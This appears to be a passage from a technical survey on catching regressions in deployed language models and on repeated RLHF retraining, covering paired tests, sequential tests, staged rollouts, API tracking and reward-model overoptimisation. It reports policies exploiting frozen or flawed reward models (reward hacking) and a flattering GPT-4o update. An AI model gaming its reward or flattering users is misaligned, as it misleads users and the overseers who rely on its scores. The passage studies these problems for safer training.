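Offline tests need less data, because both models can answer the same prompts. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) describe such a test, which they developed at Amazon to check whether compressing a model had made it less accurate. The test uses only the prompts that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that answers such a prompt correctly.

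Suppose the old and new models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and each gets about half right. Only the old model is right on 62 of them and only the new one is right on 38, so accuracy has fallen by 2.4 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least this unfavorable to the new model would occur about 1% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing of answers by prompt would give a probability of 14%, and the developer would probably dismiss the fall as noise.

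When both models answer the same N prompts, the variance of the measured difference in accuracy is f/N, where f is the share of prompts on which their results differ. If f is 10% and accuracy is near 50%, this is a fifth of the variance from testing each model on a separate set of N prompts. Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3 percentage points. Detecting a drop of that size 80% of the time takes about 69,000 prompts when f is 10%.

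Pairing also makes it easier to detect regressions from small steps. If halving a step halves both the loss of accuracy and the share of changed results, the developer needs only twice as many prompts, whereas an A/B test would need four times as many users. This advantage shrinks once random variation causes most of the changed results. Rounding errors alone can make an unchanged model's answers differ from one run to the next.

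### Slow drift

Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the complaint rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points, and can measure the rise perfectly. If twenty updates in a row each add 0.2 points, every one passes, and together they raise the rate from 5% to 9%.

Other kinds of software have the same problem. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports a strong concern at Netflix that small regressions accumulate until they seriously degrade the service. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls the medical version "bio-creep" and simulates it. In one simulation, each proposed model was slightly worse than the last on one of two measures and improved by half as much on the other. An approval rule that compared each model only with the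 most recently approved one consistently allowed the decline. Rules that required acceptable performance against every earlier approved model kept the decline under control.

In the complaints example, comparing each update with the original model would stop the third update, because it brings the total rise to 0.6 points. The accumulated change is also much easier to detect. Finding one 0.2-point rise takes about 190,000 users per group, but finding the 4-point gap between the original model and the twentieth update takes fewer than 700.

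To run this comparison on live traffic, the developer has to keep the old model in service, so some users go without real improvements. An offline comparison is much easier because the developer only has to save the old model and run it on the current prompts. A fixed baseline also blocks deliberate trade-offs, such as a model that refuses more dangerous requests but annoys more people, unless someone moves the baseline. If the baseline moves after every update, the drift returns. Comparing each new model with every earlier version adds more tests each time, and the best results among the earlier versions are probably partly due to luck.

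### False alarms and continuous checking

A developer who tracks many measures will often see one of them worsen by chance. If nothing has changed and the developer tests 40 independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The average is two false alarms per update, or about 104 a year with weekly updates.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the measures and tests each at the 0.125% level. This holds the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, but it roughly doubles the number of users needed to detect a given change. The developer can instead combine the measures into one decision. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this for benchmarks. Pooling the results works well when an update makes everything slightly worse, but it can hide damage on a single benchmark. A 2-point fall on one of 40 equally large benchmarks lowers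 the pooled score by only 0.05 points.

Repeated checking causes the same problem. Developers like to check an A/B test every day so that they can stop a harmful test early, but the 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check after a planned number of users. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers were checking repeatedly, and they built sequential tests, whose false-alarm rate holds no matter how often anyone checks.

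A simple sequential test shows how this is possible. Suppose the old complaint rate is known to be 5%, and the developer fears that the new one is 5.5%. A running score starts at 1. Each user of the new model who complains multiplies it by 0.055/0.05, or 1.1, and each user who doesn't complain multiplies it by 0.945/0.95, or about 0.995. If the true rate is still 5%, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore update the score after every user and stop the release if it reaches 20. At a true rate of 5.5% this takes roughly 12,000 users on average, and at 10% it takes about 630. (These numbers are lower than the earlier ones partly because the test treats the old rate as known.)

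The Netflix tests compare whole distributions instead of averages, because a release can leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making the longest waits longer. An assistant could likewise keep its average rating while giving more terrible answers. The tests also stop when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since otherwise a test of a harmless release could run forever.

Once everyone has the new model, developers can use change detection, which looks for a shift in a single series of measurements. A classic method is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In its one-sided form it adds up small excesses over the normal level:

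$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here x_t is the complaint rate on day t, μ is the normal rate and k is an allowance for random variation. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold. With 10,000 users a day and a normal rate of 5%, the daily rate has a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. If k is half a standard deviation and the threshold is five standard deviations, a lasting rise of 0.22 points sets off the alarm after about ten days on average. If the rate stays stable, false alarms occur about once every two and a half years.

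CUSUM has no control group, so a news event or an influx of new users can also set it off. Like the other tests, it misses slow drift if the developer resets the normal rate after every release.

### Requiring evidence of improvement

The tests above let an update through unless they detect harm. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead requires evidence that the new policy performs well enough. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the logged data to choose one promising policy and the rest to test it. It reweights the logged results to represent the new policy, then calculates a lower bound on that policy's performance at, say, 95% confidence. If the bound reaches a baseline, such as the old policy's estimated performance, the new policy passes. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The test data is kept separate because trying several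 policies on the same data would give each one a chance to pass by luck.

They tried this on a grid maze, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, and an advertising problem based on a large company's data. The allowed error rate was 5%, and fewer than 0.6% of trials in any of the three wrongly approved a policy. The amount of data needed depended on how the algorithm calculated the bound. On the car problem, the strictest method never approved a change from 50 recorded attempts but could from 900. A looser method based on resampling sometimes needed only 50. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration needed more data to make one change in the maze than any of these runs used.

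Small steps help with this kind of test. Reweighting the old model's logs reduces the effective amount of data by a factor of about 1 + χ². This factor is at least 7.4 when the policies are 2 nats apart. At 20 nats it is at least 485 million, so the logs are useless. Thomas and colleagues mixed the new policy with the old one when data were scarce, which kept the search from overfitting.

A developer who can run an A/B test doesn't need to reweight old data. But with 30,000 users per group, an update that really cuts complaints by 0.2 points has only about a 30% chance of approval at 95% confidence. Requiring that confidence would block most bad updates but also most small improvements, so it seems best suited to changes where a mistake would have serious consequences.

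The error rate also adds up over repeated updates. The 2015 paper gave an upper bound of 2δ on the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds, where δ is the error rate allowed in each round. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound to kδ. At 5% per round, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything. A developer who wants a 5% limit over all 20 rounds has to test each update at 0.25%. Even then, the guarantee assumes that future users behave like those in the data.

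### Staged rollout, holdout groups and rollback

Software companies often release a new version to a few users first, a practice called canary testing. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes the procedure at streaming companies, where engineers halt the release and restore the old version if, for example, errors increase. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives sequential tests for counts of such events, and a chat service could apply them to the number of complaints.

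The table shows what each stage of a rollout can detect at a service with 10 million users, assuming a 5% complaint rate and a comparison group of the same size.

| Share of users with the new model | Users per group | Smallest rise detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.87 points |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.28 points |
| 10% | 1 million | 0.09 points |
| 50% | 5 million | 0.04 points |

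A staged rollout therefore protects well against large regressions, which show up while few people have the new model. But a rise of 0.04 points is not detectable until half the users have it.

Some harms take longer to appear than any rollout lasts. For example, a person might come to depend on an assistant over several months. A developer can measure such effects by keeping a random group of users on an old version for a long time. Comparing this long-term holdout group with other users shows the combined effect of all the updates since then, including slow drift. The holdout users also keep the old version's faults, and some may leave because of them. The analysis therefore has to count everyone originally in the group, or the remaining users will make the old version look better than it was.

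A rollback trigger is a result, chosen before release, that will make the developer withdraw an update. Choosing it in advance makes it harder for staff to explain away bad news about a launch they want. The developer can set the threshold by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake, rather than using the usual 5% significance level. If leaving a harmful update in place is 20 times as bad as withdrawing a good one, the developer should withdraw an update whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 21. But a trigger can't catch problems the developer doesn't measure. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, for example, had done well in A/B tests. A rollback also doesn't remove the bad version's responses from the data for the next round, so the developer has to find and exclude them separately.

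### Finding the update responsible

If a harm takes two weeks to appear and the developer releases a new version every week, two or three versions could be responsible. On a five-hour cycle, which the coding company Cursor has used, there would be about 67. If only one update is at fault and an offline test can reproduce the problem, the developer can find that update in about seven tests by repeatedly halving the range of saved versions. If the harm comes from many small changes, there is no single faulty update to find.

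In spring 2026, Anthropic had trouble diagnosing a decline in its coding assistant, Claude Code, even though only three changes were responsible. All three changed the product, not the model's training. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less on April 16. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation at first, and internal tests didn't reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments also obscured the bug, which took more than a week to trace.

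The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (waiting time before a wider release) for any change that might make the model less capable.

Faults that affect only some requests are especially hard to see in an average. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that degraded responses in August and early September 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that these bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If a fault reaches 16% of requests, the average changes by only 16% of the fault's effect on those requests, and detecting it takes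 about 39 times as many users as detecting a fault with the same effect on every request.

Waiting longer between releases makes the cause of a regression easier to identify, but it also delays corrections. A developer can instead leave a small group of users on each version. Keeping 30,000 users on each of 20 versions would require 600,000 users. When several changes are ready at once, the developer can also decide at random, separately for each change, which users receive it, so that every user provides evidence about every change.

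### Tracking deployed models from outside

Customers and researchers usually can't see when a company changes a model, so some of them run their own checks. An early dataset, *ChatLog* (2023), recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

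Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputes this, arguing that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering that the number was prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed. They also objected to the coding test, which failed any answer that contained text around the program, even if the program was correct.

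The figures above come from a later version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on it, so the March version's 84.0% can't come from a fixed guess. But the critics used harder composites, with no factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the study's range have a factor below 30, and many are obvious because they end in 5 or an even digit. The March version could probably recognise the easy composites and called most other numbers prime.

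Much of the decline came from the June version ignoring an instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer was about 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6%. This supports the critics' view that behaviour had changed more than ability. The change was still a regression for customers whose software relied on the old behaviour, and the critics acknowledged that such changes can break products.

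Running benchmarks continuously is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method sends a model the letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens of a reply. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning from ten samples of each version.

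They used it to track 189 endpoints (addresses where companies serve particular models) over more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to stay the same. No provider they contacted confirmed a change. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

Some methods of detecting a change in a model need its output probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text. It looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the response, because even a slight change to the model can make one of them clearly more likely. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A provider's public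 log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter model.

Neither method shows whether a model has become worse. Ten samples may reveal that a developer has changed the weights by one training step, but measuring whether that step raised complaints by 0.05 points would still take about 3 million users per group. Chauvin and colleagues therefore propose using their method as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. In their live tracking, they compared each day's samples with the previous day's, which suited sudden changes but could miss gradual drift.

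## Simulated studies of how often to retrain

Gao and colleagues' formula for several rounds predicts that a policy can move further before it gets worse if the developer keeps retraining the reward model, provided every round goes as well as the first. Wolf and colleagues simulated repeated rounds.

### Four rounds against a gold model

Each round added 1,000 comparisons of the latest policy's responses, and a policy then trained for 6,000 steps against a new reward model. The KL penalty was 0.0001 points per nat, so a policy that moved 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points. Every version of the experiment used large rounds like these, so it tests the value of fresh feedback but provides little evidence about the effect of moving the policy only a short distance in each round.

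In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that started again from the original model kept a positive score even that far away. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round. However, most designs improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

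The narrowing gap in average scores makes the reward models look better than they were. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round the two distributions moved apart again at high KL, most quickly in the first round. A developer who tracked only the averages would miss some of this divergence.

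### What to keep from earlier rounds

By the fourth round, a developer has four sets of comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 drawn evenly from all the rounds, and on all the comparisons pooled. Pooling was clearly best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and it was already ahead in the second round. The even sample did only slightly better than the newest 1,000.

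Since the even sample also contained old data, most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having four times as many comparisons. A set of 1,000 is below the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found, so this experiment could exaggerate both the collapse in the first round and the benefit of pooling.

Old data can also help keep the reward model from repeating mistakes it has already corrected. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studied a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space and the true reward has a single peak. A small neural network learned the reward from the points that the policy tried, with five new samples after every 15 policy steps, for 4,000 rounds. Despite these frequent updates, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. Keeping the latest 500 samples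 instead of only the latest one did not reliably prevent this. When the network kept training on the full history, the policy came close to the peak.

Their explanation is that by the time the reward model corrects one overrated region, the policy has moved on to another. A network with a short memory can then presumably forget the correction. Meta had a related problem when Llama 2 lost some abilities, and went back to including samples from earlier rounds.

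Gauthier and colleagues also tested a correction that accounts for how the policy's responses will change the next reward model. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the version that a developer could use in practice beat ordinary retraining by 242 answers to 201, with 374 ties. The advantage is modest and comes from one training run of each kind.

Another option is to keep the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights into a single model. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging scores or weights did little better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the data.

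Larger reward models helped in other experiments too. In the toy problem, a wider network largely eliminated the collapse, even with a memory of only 50 samples. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar result at a more realistic scale. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF stayed stable for only 350 steps, or 950 with a set of stabilising techniques. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without those techniques. So the right time to retrain depends partly on how good the current reward model is, and a larger one may help more than an extra round.

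### Restarting or continuing

A developer must also decide where the policy starts each round. It can go back to the original model, continue from the latest policy, or start somewhere in between. Wolf and colleagues tested all three. For the in-between option they mixed the weights of the previous round's starting policy with those of its trained policy:

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta^{\text{trained}}_{k-1}$$

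With η at 1, the policy simply continues from where it stopped. A smaller η keeps only part of the last round's change.

Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their reward models were trained on the even sample of comparisons, not the full pool, but that can't explain the failure, because policies that restarted with the same kind of data improved in every round. Mixing the weights gave steady improvement, but the results stayed below those from restarting, and the worst runs did not recover.

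New comparisons can repair the reward model without repairing the policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses become less varied. If a policy gives nearly the same bad answer every time, raters have no good answer to choose and training has none to reinforce. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained for too long on example answers, which become highly resistant to improvement by reinforcement learning. Part of its proposed remedy is to merge the model back towards the original, much like the weight mixing here.

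This is a problem for the idea that many small steps are safe, which depends on later rounds being able to undo earlier mistakes. When each round continues from the last, a mistake that reduces the policy's variety also makes the next round less able to correct it. Doing many rounds then offers no protection, and it is wrong to assume, as Gao and colleagues do, that every round goes equally well.

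Restarting avoids inherited damage, but it gives up the aim of keeping each version close to the one before. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy. Two policies can each be 50 nats from the original model and much further from each other. Users could therefore notice a large change after an update even if the developer added only a little data.

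The experiment is much weaker evidence against small steps with good monitoring. Every round ran for its full 6,000 steps, and the next round continued from the result, however bad it was. A developer who measured true quality could have stopped near the peak and continued from there. The result shows how important it is to catch damage before the next round starts, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for any design that doesn't restart.

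### When continuing works

Other simulations have continued from the latest policy with better results. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy was still likely to write.

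An 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the resulting summaries to the reference summaries more often with each stage:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, one reward model | 59.7% |
| Two stages | 68.6% |
| Three stages | 71.7% |
| Four stages | 74.4% |
| Five stages | 74.9% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the gains had nearly stopped by the fifth stage. Much of the improvement may not have come from retraining, since the win rate still reached 67.5% when Ackermann and colleagues kept the first reward model and updated only the reference policy for the KL penalty. The reweighting was also mild, as a comparison whose responses had become a thousand times less probable still counted about 99% as much as before.

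They also varied the interval between retrainings. Retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave a lower final reward than retraining every 100,000. They suspect the cause is the value network, which PPO uses to predict the score a response should get. They reset it whenever the reward model changed, and its predictions were poor for about the first 20,000 samples. With a short interval, the policy would then be learning from bad predictions much of the time. This problem is specific to PPO with resets, and training methods without a value network should avoid it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also found that longer intervals worked better, though it studied the interval between resets of the reference policy.

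The exact interval may not matter much if each round of retraining uses new judgements. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger model stood in for a human expert and graded fresh responses at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred steps. The policy continued training from where it was, and reasonable changes in the interval generally had little effect on the results.

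Updating the reward at all matters more than how often it is updated. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared a frozen reward with one that kept learning to distinguish the policy's responses from human demonstrations. The policy exploited the frozen reward through the length of its responses. The updated reward could adapt to this, and alternating between reward and policy updates caused no visible instability.

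Some methods now update the reward model continually without new human ratings. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's responses into good and bad examples, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds information from the policy back into the reward model. Such updates may make better use of the information already in the reward model, but they add no new evidence about what people want. If the policy develops a habit that the reward model scores highly but raters would dislike, sorting responses by those scores could reinforce the reward model's error.

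### Updating after every 64 choices

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of update frequencies. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In place of human raters, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model made its choices in batches of 64, and the team compared four ways of using them.

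| Method | Responses that the rater compares | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the initial policy | One training run after all the choices |
| Periodic | From the latest policy | Full retraining every 400 batches, from the original model and with all the data so far |
| Online | From the current policy | A small adjustment after every batch |
| Information-directed | From the current policy, chosen to be informative | A small adjustment after every batch |

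All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

That tenfold gain comes from both frequent updates and a better choice of which responses to compare. The online method requests feedback on two responses chosen at random from sixteen. The information-directed method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates which response would be preferred, and requests feedback on the pair for which their estimates differ most. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment about water-rich vegetables, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

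Asghari and colleagues give the tenfold figure only for the full method and plot the win rates of the others. They conclude that online learning and directed exploration each bring enormous gains. Comparing the online and information-directed methods isolates the effect of exploration fairly well, because the two train in nearly the same way. Comparing offline and periodic training does the same for the effect of fresh responses.

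The online method differs from the periodic method in much more than how often it retrains. It never restarts, it trains the policy on the best and worst of sixteen responses, and it includes a further change to the training signal. The headline result at 20,000 choices also doesn't show the effect of retraining every 400 batches, because 400 batches is 25,600 choices. At 20,000, the periodic method has not yet made its first update and is the same as offline training.

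The team also projects a thousandfold gain, with 1 million choices matching the results of 1 billion. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so this projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000 and is much weaker evidence than the tenfold result.

Restarting takes far more compute as the interval shrinks. For 200,000 choices, or 3,125 batches, retraining on all the data every 400 batches means processing about 14,000 batches, while retraining after every batch means processing about 4.9 million. Any method that updates this often has to continue from the current policy, an approach that failed for Wolf and colleagues.

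It probably worked here partly because the policy had much less time to exploit each reward model. The policy took two small steps between reward model updates, compared with 6,000 in the earlier experiment. That favours a short update interval. However, the reward model was also far larger, and a penalty pulled the policy towards a moving average of its recent weights, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the interval.

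### Why online training tanks

Small, frequent updates did not by themselves prevent performance from falling. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods "tank", with the win rate rising for a number of batches and then falling sharply. A lower learning rate delayed the fall, and returning to a policy saved before it avoided its effects, but both performed worse than the team's own method. The lower learning rate shrinks useful changes as well as harmful ones, while returning to the earlier checkpoint loses whatever the policy could have learned from later feedback. Continuing from that checkpoint with the same method would probably lead to another fall.

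Their solution is a small change to the training signal. For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the signal is

$$s = p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer Y. The team calls the small positive number ε an "affirmative nudge". Suppose p is 0.7. Without the nudge, the better response gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. If ε is 0.02, the signals become +0.22 and −0.18. Training still favours the better response, but it reinforces that response slightly more strongly than it discourages the worse one.

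Without the nudge, training only rewards widening the gap between the two responses. The gap can widen even while both become less probable, as long as the worse one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to text that nobody has judged. *R3L* (2026) describes this process in training where failures outnumber successes. Pushing down common wrong words spreads their probability thinly across the vocabulary, and without a strong push towards something better, the policy's output becomes more random. This plausibly explains tanking, although the experiment with the nudge doesn't prove it.

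The sampling method may help explain why such a small constant works. When generating responses for the rater, the team samples each token from only the policy's five most probable tokens. For randomly chosen responses, adding the same constant to every signal then raises the combined probability of those five tokens on average, which would counteract the leak to the rest of the vocabulary. If the team sampled from the policy's full distribution instead, the constant would have no effect on average.

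The nudge has to stay small because a policy also needs to learn what to avoid. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) removed all negative signals when training a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools. Without them, the model stopped using tools and averaged 9.8% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 36.2% with them.

For repeated RLHF, tanking shows that a smaller optimiser step can postpone a failure without removing its cause. To roll back to the last good checkpoint, a developer has to measure true quality during training. This is easy with a simulator that gives an exact preference probability for each test prompt. With one human choice on each of 1,000 prompts, the win rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the developer could easily miss the start of a decline.

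### What simulated raters can show

Asghari and colleagues made their simulated rater noisier than the gold models in the other experiments. It chooses between responses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, instead of always choosing the higher-scoring one. This is an improvement, but independent random errors average out as the choices accumulate, and people's mistakes often don't. For example, if most raters trust a confident but false answer, asking more of them only increases the reward model's confidence in its high score for that answer.

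The same simulator supplies the training choices and judges the final policy, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the simulator is scored as an improvement. A more efficient learning method might just find such flaws sooner. Ackermann and colleagues checked their results with GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, and the win rate still rose, from 57.0% with ordinary PPO to 70.4% with three stages. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one gold model, but GPT-4.1 nano was again both rater and judge.

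Simulated raters also never tire, and their standards stay fixed even in simulations of longer conversations. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) has a language model play the user in four rounds of deployment, with 400 conversations in each. This makes the experiment reproducible, but real users may change between rounds because of the previous version's responses.

Directed exploration might lose some of its advantage with human raters. It selects pairs on which the reward model's estimates disagree, and people may also find some of those pairs hard to judge. In the simulation, a rater's reliability depends only on the difference between two scores. Real raters might be least reliable when a response contains a subtle factual error, and those could be the kind of pairs the method selects.

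How the designs compare is more likely to carry over to human raters than the exact numbers are. Collecting more comparisons should still help, and a policy that has lost its variety should still be hard to repair. The best retraining interval depends much more on practical details. A simulator answers immediately, but if each batch of 64 human choices took an hour, 3,125 batches in sequence would take 130 days. A developer could save time by collecting larger batches, but the policy would go longer between corrections.

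## Experiments that limit how far the model moves

Wolf and colleagues let the policy move a long way in every round. Other researchers have limited how far it moves and measured its gold reward. This limit might lead training to a better policy, or it might only stop training before the damage starts, which a developer can also do by ending the run early.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. They plotted the gold reward against the policy's distance from its starting point, and all the runs followed the same curve, with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point.

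The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which only widened the gap between that reward and true quality. Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off for the rest of their experiments.

A penalty that works like early stopping can still be convenient, because it keeps the policy at roughly the same distance from its starting point without anyone watching the run. But to choose the penalty's strength, a developer has to know roughly where the gold reward peaks, as they would for early stopping. If the penalty is too weak, the policy still passes the peak, but later, much as a lower learning rate delayed the fall in Asghari and colleagues' online training.

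Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of a training run), and they mostly used PPO's defaults. Even their runs without a KL penalty had another limit, because PPO restrains each update relative to a very recent policy. This made the model move away from the initial policy much more slowly, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why. Their experiment therefore compares training under both limits with training under PPO's limit alone, and it gives little evidence about training with neither.

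Gao and colleagues also concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the highest scorer. With n at 1,000, the selected responses have a KL divergence of only about 5.9 nats from the original policy. Reinforcement learning had to move much further to produce the same improvement, and the same damage.

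### Moving the reference during training

Later experiments changed the reference policy from which the penalty measures distance. With reference resets, a developer trains the policy near a reference for a while, then makes the current policy the new reference and continues training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this on Reddit summaries. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so any benefit came from the resets, not fresh feedback. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

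| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four policies a great deal but did not help the strongest one. They also made little difference to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model.

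The theory doesn't predict these gains, because resets with an unchanged reward model should have the same effect as a proportionally weaker penalty. The researchers tested this by training the smaller Pythia model with a range of fixed penalties, and none matched the resets. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the path it takes can affect the result. A penalty that weakens gradually would be a closer comparison, because resets also weaken the constraint in stages.

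The researchers explain this by what happens late in each stage. Just after a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient is large, meaning that small changes to the weights would change the reward a lot. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and so do the reward model's errors on the policy's current responses, so the next stage starts with a more accurate score. The researchers therefore kept training well after the reward stopped rising, when a developer worried about overoptimisation would probably have stopped.

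### Flat and steep regions

If this explanation is right, a developer could aim for a small gradient directly and not limit distance at all. Gradient regularisation does this. Let J be the average proxy reward, and let ∇J be its gradient with respect to the model's weights. Training then maximises

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flat regions, where nearby policies score about as well, over sharp peaks.

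The argument for flatness assumes that very similar responses have similar true quality. If the reward model gives two such responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Suppose that the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most *a*, and that a share P of the policy's response pairs are similar but have proxy scores more than K apart. The reward model's average loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

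$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(a)\big)^2\,P$$

With K = 2, a = 0.1 and P = 10%, the extra loss is at least 0.025, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. Sharp differences between similar responses prove that the reward model is wrong, but a flat reward model could still mislead training, for example by giving every flattering answer an extra point. The researchers acknowledge that gradient regularisation might even encourage reward hacking in such a case. Their proof that flat regions have fewer sharp differences also relies on a simplified policy whose actions are continuous, unlike a language model's.

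The researchers compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results against reference answers. They tuned the strength of each restraint and stopped every run early, based on its win rate on the training prompts.

| Restraint | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
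| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

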